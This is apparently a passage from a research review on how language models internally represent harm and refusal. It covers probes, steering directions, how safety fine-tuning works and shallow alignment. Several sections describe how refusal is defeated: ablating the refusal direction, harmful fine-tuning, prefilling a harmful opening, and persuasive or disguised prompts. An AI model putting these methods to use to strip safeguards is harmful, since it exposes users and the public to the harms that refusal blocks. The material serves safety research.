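| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0.79 | 32.7% |
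| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

At the instruction token, the linear probe catches about as much as the model's refusals or a classifier that never sees the model's activations. The small neural network clearly beat refusal in only two models and clearly lost in two, although it looks better in the table. The wording explanation predicts these results if "wording" includes the general meaning that a sentence embedding captures, not just individual words.

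Latent Guard at the template token does beat refusal, clearly so in 12 models. To see where the gain comes from, let $r$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Let $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the share of those refused prompts that the reader flags, and $h_{\text{ans}}$ the share it flags among the harmful prompts that the model answers. The reader catches $r\,h_{\text{ref}} + (1-r)\,h_{\text{ans}}$ in total. Subtracting $r$ gives its gain over refusal:

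$$\Delta = (1-r)\,h_{\text{ans}} - r\,(1-h_{\text{ref}})$$

The medians are $r = 0.32$, $h_{\text{ref}} = 0.94$ and $h_{\text{ans}} = 0.18$. The reader therefore adds $0.68 \times 0.18$, about 0.12, by flagging prompts that the model answered, and loses $0.32 \times 0.06$, about 0.02, by missing prompts that the model refused, for a net gain of about 0.10. Mishra and colleagues report a median gain of 0.074. The two figures differ because each input is a separate median over 15 models, and a gain calculated from separate medians need not equal the median gain.

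The probe's whole gain over the model must come from harmful prompts that were counted as answered. The study counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a stock refusal phrase. When an outside language model read 135 of these replies to harmful prompts, it found harmful help in only 13. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in words that were not on the list. Some of the probe's apparent advantage over the model therefore comes from the way the phrase search classified replies.

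The effect of adding training examples supports the plan explanation. If a probe at the template token reads a judgement of harm, more examples with harm labels should improve it. If it reads the plan, they should make it worse by pulling it away from the contrast between refused and answered prompts. When the number of examples per class rose from 100 to 2,000, the linear probe's gain over refusal fell from 0.082 to −0.025, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

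The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more beat refusal by 0.04 to 0.10, while none of the rest had a median gain much above 0.03. A graded score that tracks refusal can still beat it because the score also registers near-refusals, which a yes-or-no label discards. The score is therefore a useful early estimate of whether the model will refuse, but a poor independent check, because it misses the same harms the model misses.

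### Evidence for more than wording or plan

However, there is good evidence that a harm signal can exist without a plan to refuse. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from all prompts and fitted a harm direction from 100 examples per class in 12 small models. The mean AUROC was 0.982, and the direction also worked on harmful datasets not used to fit it. In versions of the models whose weights had been edited to remove refusal, AUROCs stayed within 0.003 of the originals.

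It is weaker evidence that the probe detects more than surface wording. Schwarz's word-count classifiers also reached 0.976 to 0.987 on similar data, and directions fitted much like Llorente-Saguer's had a lower AUROC on the same-topic pairs. Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction depends on how the researcher reads the activations. Within the same layer, taking the highest value of each coordinate over the request's tokens gave a direction about 73° away from the one at the last token of the formatted prompt. Removing the last-token direction hardly affected detection by the other method. A successful probe has therefore found one direction that separates the two groups, but the model may not use that direction.

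*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) reports mixed results from a similar method. Detectors using activations and detectors using word counts had the same average AUROC, 0.728, across 11 datasets, each left out of the fitting in turn. On cases about breaches of regulations, with the stated outcomes removed, activations scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, so the activations did contain information beyond vocabulary. But detection accuracy did not change when the researchers deleted the relevant rule or replaced it with another, which suggests that the detectors detect a general signal of wrongdoing, not a judgement that a case breaks a particular rule.

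The depth at which harm becomes readable might also help show what a probe reads. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that probes work best in early to middle layers when the harmless prompts are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and in substantially later layers when they are hard to tell apart. This fits the probes reading a concept of harm that takes the network more computation than spotting a word. However, the probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, where Mishra and colleagues found that later layers follow the refusal decision, so that decision could explain the later peak equally well.

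The best evidence that a harm probe detects a model's judgement, and not only features of the text, comes from Mishra and colleagues. On harmful prompts with a persuasive justification, a linear probe at the instruction token had an AUROC 0.11 higher than a sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. The model's plan for its response is an unlikely explanation, because activations at that token mostly don't track the individual model's refusals. The probe needed 2,000 examples per class, though, and a text classifier built on a larger model might match it.

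The same probes handled harmless prompts with alarming words better than the embedding classifiers did. With the threshold set on those prompts alone, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the disguised harmless requests, while the models refused only 4%.

### How much of the gap survives

A gap remains after these controls, but it is much smaller than a near-perfect AUROC next to a low refusal rate suggests. Much of the difference comes from where the probe's threshold is set. When Mishra and colleagues set it on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful prompts that the models answered, and 79% of the disguised ones. It also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, so the first two figures alone overstate how much harm the models recognize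 but fail to act on. At a threshold that matched the models' false-alarm rate of 4.5%, the probe had no advantage over refusal on the full set of prompts.

At the template token, there are still some real cases of models detecting harm but not refusing. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, Latent Guard flagged 406 harmful prompts, about 8% of those put to the three models, that counted as answered and were not flagged by the models' probability of opening with a refusal word. The researchers read the openings of 12 of the replies and found that three or four complied outright. If that share held for the rest, the flagged prompts with outright compliance would make up only 2% to 3% of all the harmful prompts, although 12 replies are too few for a firm estimate. Latent Guard may also have detected a weak tendency to refuse in those cases, not a separate judgement of harm.

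*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* avoids the problem with stock phrases, because language models judged the replies and human annotators confirmed the labels. Among requests that the model answered, the probe caught about 71 of the 340 with the mildest wording and 7 of the 12 with the bluntest. The study probably enlarged the gap by setting the probe's threshold on ordinary chat prompts and by counting a request as answered if even one of eight replies complied. Because of that counting rule, the model may usually have refused some of the requests that the probe flagged.

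The gap between detecting harm and acting on it could be largest for persuasively framed requests. The models refused only 4.7% of them, while probes on the instruction tokens flagged as many as 26% at the same overall false-alarm rate. The low refusal rate again overstates the models' failures, since only 4 of the 45 audited answers to such requests gave harmful help.

Most of the harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse could be recognised from their text. Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe, compares a prompt with a written definition of harm and has no access to the models' activations. With its false-alarm rate matched to the models', it caught 66.8% of the harmful reworded prompts, including 52% of those that counted as answered. Either the models did not compute an equally good judgement, or their activations encode it in a form that these simple probes cannot extract.

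## How recognising harm leads to refusal inside the network

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, the refusal appears to form in stages. Information about harm becomes readable in the middle layers as the network processes the request. A signal that predicts refusal then appears at the template tokens, and the last layers raise the probability of words such as "I cannot". Probes give only correlational evidence about these stages, but intervening on the activations can give causal evidence.

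### Harm in the middle layers

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traced these stages in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English and five Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. A probe for the language of the request was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18.

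Harm becomes readable in the same middle layers where language is hardest to read. Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction for each of six languages and compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 when two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 11, the cosine was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six.

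Refusal is less consistent across languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second model in the study, complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that models do detect harm in the other languages. But weaker detection could still be part of the cause. In their results for Sarvam-30B, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were 37 units apart in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and the harm probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

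This evidence is all correlational. To test for causation, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases. Because the same direction was added for every request, the model must already have represented the harmful and harmless requests differently, even though it had answered both. Adding the direction at layer 8 raised refusals of the harmful requests to 93%, while adding it at layer 14 produced only 29%, which suggests that the decision forms between those two layers.

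### A refusal signal at the template tokens

The best-known causal evidence about refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at every layer and template token, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal without changing much else. When they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, while its scores on general knowledge and maths tests barely changed. When they added the direction, the model refused harmless requests as well. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

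That reply could come from a direction that represents refusal or from one that represents danger. Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction only for its effect, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm". Their data could not distinguish the two, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where models accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the activations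 for the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

So the activations group by harmfulness at the instruction token and by the model's behaviour at the template token. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model encodes harm first and refusal a few tokens later. Mishra and colleagues later found that harm scores follow a model's own refusals only at the template token, which fits this account.

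*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another explanation that the clusters alone don't rule out. The template token might also encode harm, and the model might misjudge the requests that it handles wrongly. Measuring at the instruction token is also a problem, because requests end in different words and punctuation marks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at this position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the requests' final tokens explained their scores along that direction.

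### Testing the two directions separately

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show whether the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a model that recognises harm should agree rather than refuse. In the version in their conference slides, the model reads that a user wants to make a cake and must answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

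The model normally answers "No" for the cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For a user who wants to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

The result for the harm direction is good causal evidence, because a direction that merely triggered refusal would have pushed the model toward "No", and this one pushed it toward "Yes". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged answer about the cake to mean that the model's judgement of harm had not changed. But the bomb example suggests that the refusal direction pushes the answer toward "No" whatever the request, which could hide a change in judgement.

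*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test with a matched control, and the result held for a Qwen model but not for a Llama model. Another experiment in the study supports the separation more directly. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from AI2, lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly affected its moral judgements, which scored 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions.

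Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They report in their abstract that this had "minimal impact on the model's internal belief of harmfulness", where "belief" means which cluster an activation is closer to. If so, training can remove refusal while leaving the harm signal in place, which would widen the gap between detecting harm and acting on it.

Latent Guard, the monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the two clusters, was built to use the surviving signal. For Qwen2, it recognised 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Those figures cover only harmful prompts, so they don't account for false alarms. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison at matched false-alarm rates, Latent Guard at the instruction token did worse than the models' own refusals. It is also uncertain whether Latent Guard reads a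 judgement of harm at all.

### From harm to the words of a refusal

These experiments show that adding a harm signal can produce refusal, but not whether refusal normally depends on such a signal. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests in 42 pairs. If refusal depends on the swapped part, swapping it should change the model's tendency to refuse.

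Reblitz-Richardson first swapped activations along a single harm direction, then across a three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text. Widening the swap increased its effect on the model's moral judgements, but its effect on refusal did not grow beyond what the harm direction alone had produced. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Refusal in this model therefore depends on a harm signal but uses little of the wider moral information in the activations. The result may not hold for other models, since refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broader moral content.

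The signal also has to pass through the template token just before the reply, where Reblitz-Richardson estimated that activations effectively vary along only 9 to 15 dimensions in all four models tested. At positions within the text, the estimate was more than 33 in the three models with reported figures. This finding is correlational, but it may help explain why changing one direction at the template tokens has such a large effect.

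In Sarvam-30B, the changes associated with refusal are largest in the last layers. Kompella and Mahajan computed a refusal direction from the difference between replies that refused and replies that complied. The size of that difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, although activations at layer 18 are unusually large anyway. The refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. The cosine between them was at most 0.10 on average at every layer, though it reached 0.15 in single languages.

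Kompella and Mahajan also tested whether a harm signal could reach the output in a single run of the network. They added the harm direction at layer 10, then applied the model's output matrix at that layer and each later one to see which words the activations made more likely. At layer 10, the probability of a refusal word rose about 5.5-fold. The increase faded over the next few layers, and at the output a refusal word was about a quarter as likely as without the addition. Refusals appeared only when the researchers added the direction again for every new token. In this model, the harm signal seems to lead to refusal gradually, through the reasoning that the model writes. A model that answers immediately may work differently, though *HARC* (2026) also treats harm and refusal signals within the reply as important.

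Some late components make refusal less likely. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of the last attention layer, Sarvam-30B refused 54% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. It also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This is causal evidence that the last layers can prevent a refusal even when the model already has enough information to refuse.

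The late layers may also explain why refusal varies between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its specialised subnetworks, or experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most associated with harm in each language at each layer. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. This evidence is only correlational, and nobody has shown that making the experts more alike across languages would even out refusals.

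### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

A probe's direction only has to separate two groups of activations. A steering direction must move an activation to values the network naturally produces, and later layers must respond to it. The earlier two-coordinate example, in which the coordinates rise and fall together within each class, shows how the two directions can differ. The difference of means points from the harmless mean, (1, 1), to the harmful mean, (3, 1).

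Logistic regression gave the direction (5.6, −4.4) instead. Steering from the harmless mean along this direction until the first coordinate reaches 3 gives about (3, −0.6). But among real harmful activations with a first coordinate of 3, the second coordinate averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The steered activation is more than 2.5 standard deviations below that average, so later layers may respond to it in ways that have little to do with harm.

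Bajwa and Poesio compared directions found by logistic regression and by difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection on unfamiliar data, and difference of means was better for steering. This pattern did not hold for sycophancy, perhaps because the examples differed mainly in their last word. Detection of high stakes worked best at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, and the reason may be that the network has already used the information by layer 20.

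They also found that steering can change what a model reports while barely changing what it does. On unfamiliar conversations, adding the high-stakes direction at double strength shifted the model's yes-or-no answers about the stakes by more than the usual difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. Its written replies barely changed. Their score for how strongly they showed the behaviour rose from 1.67 to 2.38 on a 10-point scale.

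*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) studied the same problem with questions about made-up things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on Gemma-2-2B separated real from made-up names with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward, yet the model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about made-up names. Adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model invent answers more often.

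In their main measurement, Galeone and colleagues found a cosine of 0.12, or an angle of about 83°, between a detection direction and a refusal direction. They built both directions from the output matrix, which has one vector for each token. The detection direction is the average vector for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction is the average for refusing words minus the average for complying words. The cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after it, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the gap between detecting and refusing.

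That conclusion is doubtful because the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the token vectors had equal length and were otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The reported cosine therefore probably reflects the choice of words more than how models process made-up names. Its stability under instruction tuning also shows only that the output matrix hardly changed. The activations did change, since tuning reversed which group scored higher along the detection direction.

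A detection direction fitted to activations avoids the overlap, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. But a low cosine doesn't predict behaviour either, since Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about a made-up name. Galeone and colleagues' two detection directions both separated the groups almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. As with harm, many directions can detect the same property, and later layers may not use the one that a probe finds.

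They then tried steering with a mixture of the two directions,

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos\theta\, d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta\, d_{\text{ref}\perp},$$

where $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. With $\theta$ set to 15°, refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 with more plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real things. The rotation itself may have contributed little, though. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the pure detection direction at the same strength produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The harder test did not include the unrotated direction.

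A safety system can avoid the problem by using one direction to detect harm and another to trigger refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes such a system for Falcon-Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. A linear probe checks each prompt once. If it detects harm, the system strengthens a separately computed refusal direction throughout the reply.

### More than two directions

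One direction for harm and one for refusal is a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search directly for directions that control refusal, instead of taking a difference of means. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

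$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of its basis directions $b_i$, except zero, and moving along any of these combinations changes refusal. This does not contradict the earlier finding that one direction is enough to control refusal, since other directions can also be enough.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B: refusals of harmful content and refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. Removing the features aligned with one kind mainly reduced that kind, and the two kinds depended on different layers.

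Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other. Later layers are non-linear, so a change along one direction at layer 10 may alter the activation along the other at layer 15. The harm and refusal directions can therefore be dependent despite the low cosines between them, and the steering experiments on Sarvam-30B show that they are.

A low cosine can also come from the choice of examples. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, which at first suggested that refusal used a feature separate from harm. The researchers dropped that claim after finding that refusals of harmless requests with alarming words had distorted the comparison. In a test that varied harm and alarming words separately, refusal depended mainly on harm.

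Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, arguing that no linear subspace is specific to safety in the weights or activations of five Llama and Qwen models. For activations, they compared the main directions of variation for maths problems and for two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for all three sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and those for the two harmful sets were not consistently closer to each other than to those for the maths problems.

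A harm probe can still work despite this result, because the directions in which activations vary most need not be the ones that separate harmful from harmless. Suppose harmful and harmless activations vary widely along the same two axes but differ by a small, constant amount along a third. Their main directions of variation would be identical, yet a probe on the third axis would separate them perfectly. Refusal may well be a similar case, since Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 was among the 10% of directions with the least variance.

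The evidence about weights more strongly challenges defences that try to isolate safety. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier safety training. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together, and maths ability fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions. If the safety-training directions were specific to safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness and spared the new maths skill.

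## What behavioural fine-tuning changes in a model

Safety fine-tuning changes how a model replies, but its loss depends only on the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The loss therefore can't distinguish between different internal routes to the same reply. Let $x$ be a prompt plus the part of the reply written so far. The lower layers turn $x$ into an activation $h(x)$, and the upper layers $g$ turn that activation into token probabilities. Now take a second network, with layers $h'$ and $g'$, such that

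$$g'(h'(x)) = g(h(x))$$

for every $x$ in the training data. Every term of the loss is then the same for both networks. This holds even if $g$ produces refusals from a harm signal in $h$, while $g'$ ignores that signal and produces them from something else. The two networks may behave differently on any other prompt.

A toy model shows what can go wrong. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let $s$ be 1 if the wording is alarming and 0 if it is mild. The model refuses with probability $\sigma(ah + bs - 3)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. Suppose every harmful request in the training data has alarming wording and every harmless one has mild wording. Only the sum $a + b$ then affects the loss, and these three settings fit the training data equally well:

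| What drives refusal | $a$, $b$ | Harmful, alarming (in training) | Harmless, mild (in training) | Harmful, mild (new) | Harmless, alarming (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 6, 0 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Harm and wording | 3, 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Wording only | 0, 6 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

A probe that reads $h$ would detect harm perfectly in all three cases. In the wording-only setting, the model still answers almost every mildly worded harmful request, and it also over-refuses.

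The weights that training reaches depend on their starting values and on the strength of each feature. For a single example with label $y$ (1 for refuse) and refusal probability $p$, the gradient is $(p-y)h$ for $a$ and $(p-y)s$ for $b$. The two gradients are equal on all the training data, so gradient descent from zero ends with equal weights. If alarming wording instead produces a signal of 3, $b$ grows three times as fast as $a$. Wording then contributes nine times as much as harm to the refusal score, because its weight and its signal are both three times as large. Harm supplies 0.6 of the total of 6, and the model refuses a mildly worded harmful request only 8% of the time.

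Adding harmful requests in mild wording and harmless ones in alarming wording to the training set would reduce the ambiguity, because only the harm-only setting would fit the data. Real safety datasets contain some of both, so the derivation can't show which route a real model learns.

### Small changes over existing abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a task with the same kind of ambiguity. They took a small transformer that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a new one. In some training sets, the new letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the old one. If that number is 3, a model can get every training answer right by counting the old letter and adding 3. On a string with four of the old letter and two of the new one, this shortcut gives 7 instead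 of 2.

In experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying ability and typically added a change on top of it, called a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back, and a linear probe could still recover the old answer from the activations. A few steps of further training also revived abilities that seemed to have disappeared. The tasks were mostly artificial, and the learning rates were low, as is usual in fine-tuning, so heavier training might change more.

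Preference training against toxic language gave a similar result in an early language model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The output of each MLP is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i^\top x),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds, and $v_i$ is what it then adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues fitted a probe for toxic text and picked out the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ pointed most nearly along the probe's direction. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text.

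On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after fine-tuning. The neurons that promote toxic text were still there, and their vectors had hardly changed. They responded less because many small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the region that activates them. Making just seven of these neurons more sensitive raised the toxicity score back to 0.458.

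Quieter toxic neurons explain only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after training. This reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In every model, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons had shifted toward less toxicity and the rest toward more, so the improvement was the net result of many small shifts. Like the earlier study, this one found that DPO barely changes the weights, but it found the effect spread across far more of the network.

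Both studies show that a large change in what a model writes needs only a small change in the network, which can leave earlier features in place. Neither study examines whether the model recognises harm in a request.

Preference training can also reduce a model's loss in ways its developers did not intend. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) did preference training with a small adapter that could only turn a model's interpretable features up or down. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with features for concepts such as honesty. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights in other ways, so it might not rely on the same features.

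### What safety training adds

Safety fine-tuning seems to build on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial instructions that combined a task with an object. Only the combination could make an instruction unsafe. For example, designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is not. They compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of harmful replies. All three made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs, so safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 supported these results.

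Disguised unsafe inputs had activations close to those of safe inputs, so they didn't trigger the change. The model failed to recognise the harm, rather than recognising it and failing to act. In tests by Ding and colleagues, disguised requests also lay closer to the harmless group.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how safety fine-tuning shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B, using the 3.1 Instruct version. They trained it to refuse disguised harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A standard score for harmful replies fell from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they recorded activations $x$ before training and $T(x)$ after it, then found the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that minimise

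$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(x) - (Wx + b)\rVert^2.$$

If training had not changed the activations, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so the main directions of $W - I$ show what training changed.

Supervised training changed the model's activations mostly along a few directions. In the first ten layers, it changed them along essentially one direction, and the number of directions peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Some smaller directions responded to signs that a request was disguised, including one at layer 14 that responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional".

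Pan and colleagues suggest that these directions lack features the model already had, such as recognition of toxic content, because those features needed no update. If so, safety training mostly adds a response to an existing harm signal. This would fit with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training a model to accept harmful requests barely affects its harm signal. But Pan and colleagues did not test this interpretation directly. Their starting model had also already been through safety training, so the results show only what a further round adds.

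The route to refusal also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: with plain demonstrations, with demonstrations that include reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a preference method. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain demonstrations and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect on refusal after plain demonstrations was an attention head that suppressed it. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP in the last layer that promoted refusal.

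This is good evidence that training models to refuse does not determine how they compute refusal. However, the models also behaved differently, so the comparison doesn't cleanly show different computations producing the same outputs. The Llama models gave harmful replies to 34% of one set of harmful prompts after training on plain demonstrations, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. ORPO also used a different set of training prompts, since it needs pairs of replies.

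### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, even though the loss is summed over all of them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B chat models with their base models. On the same harmful answers, the KL divergence between each pair's predictions was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. When a reply began with harmful text, the chat models often continued it, and the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

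Even the base models gave mostly safe replies when the reply began with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when its reply was prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models already learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening of a reply.

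Qi and colleagues also explain why training rarely reaches the later tokens. People who write demonstrations almost never start with a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and these soon stop opening harmfully. If a model begins to comply with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected reward on a harmful request is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{opens with a refusal}] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{begins to comply}].$$

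If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, teaching the model to recover from every harmful opening would raise the expected reward by at most 0.001.

Later work shows that this shallowness depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Standard DPO still had some effect between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, but its average suppression there was 3.3 on the paper's scale, compared with 9.0 for staged training.

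*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a reply and reading the activations at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart there as they went on, while the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that a model can continue a harmful reply even though its activations would reveal the harm if the tokens were inserted. The signal may grow simply because a longer harmful reply contains more evidence of harm.

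A fine-tuned model can also begin its reply with a refusal and still give harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, on 300 harmful coding examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and measured the probability that it would begin with a refusal. For 32 requests, this probability was at least 0.9, and 22 of those 32 replies began with a refusal and then gave harmful content. The same happened for 52 of the 68 requests with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

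General harmful examples instead cut the same model's average probability of opening with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05, although Tian and colleagues measured this on other requests. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore break refusal either at the opening or after it. In the second case, training on harmful answers may have weakened the tendency Qi and colleagues saw in base models to continue a refusal once it has begun.

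Results from SAFEHOLD, a defence by Tian and colleagues, support the view that later tokens need their own training signal. While a model learns from a user's data, SAFEHOLD also trains it to refuse eight fixed harmful prompts and keeps its first-token probabilities on those prompts close to their original values. Across five models fine-tuned on harmful data, the average rate of harmful replies was 95% without a defence. It fell to 62% when the refusal training covered only the first token, and to 23% when it covered the whole refusal. Training on outputs alone can therefore make refusals considerably more robust, since SAFEHOLD sets no target for activations.

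### Whether the harm signal has moved or disappeared

A probe fitted before fine-tuning may work less well afterwards because the harm information has moved to another direction or because it is gone. Researchers can check by fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model. If the new probe works, the information is still there. If it also fails, a linear probe can no longer detect it at that layer.

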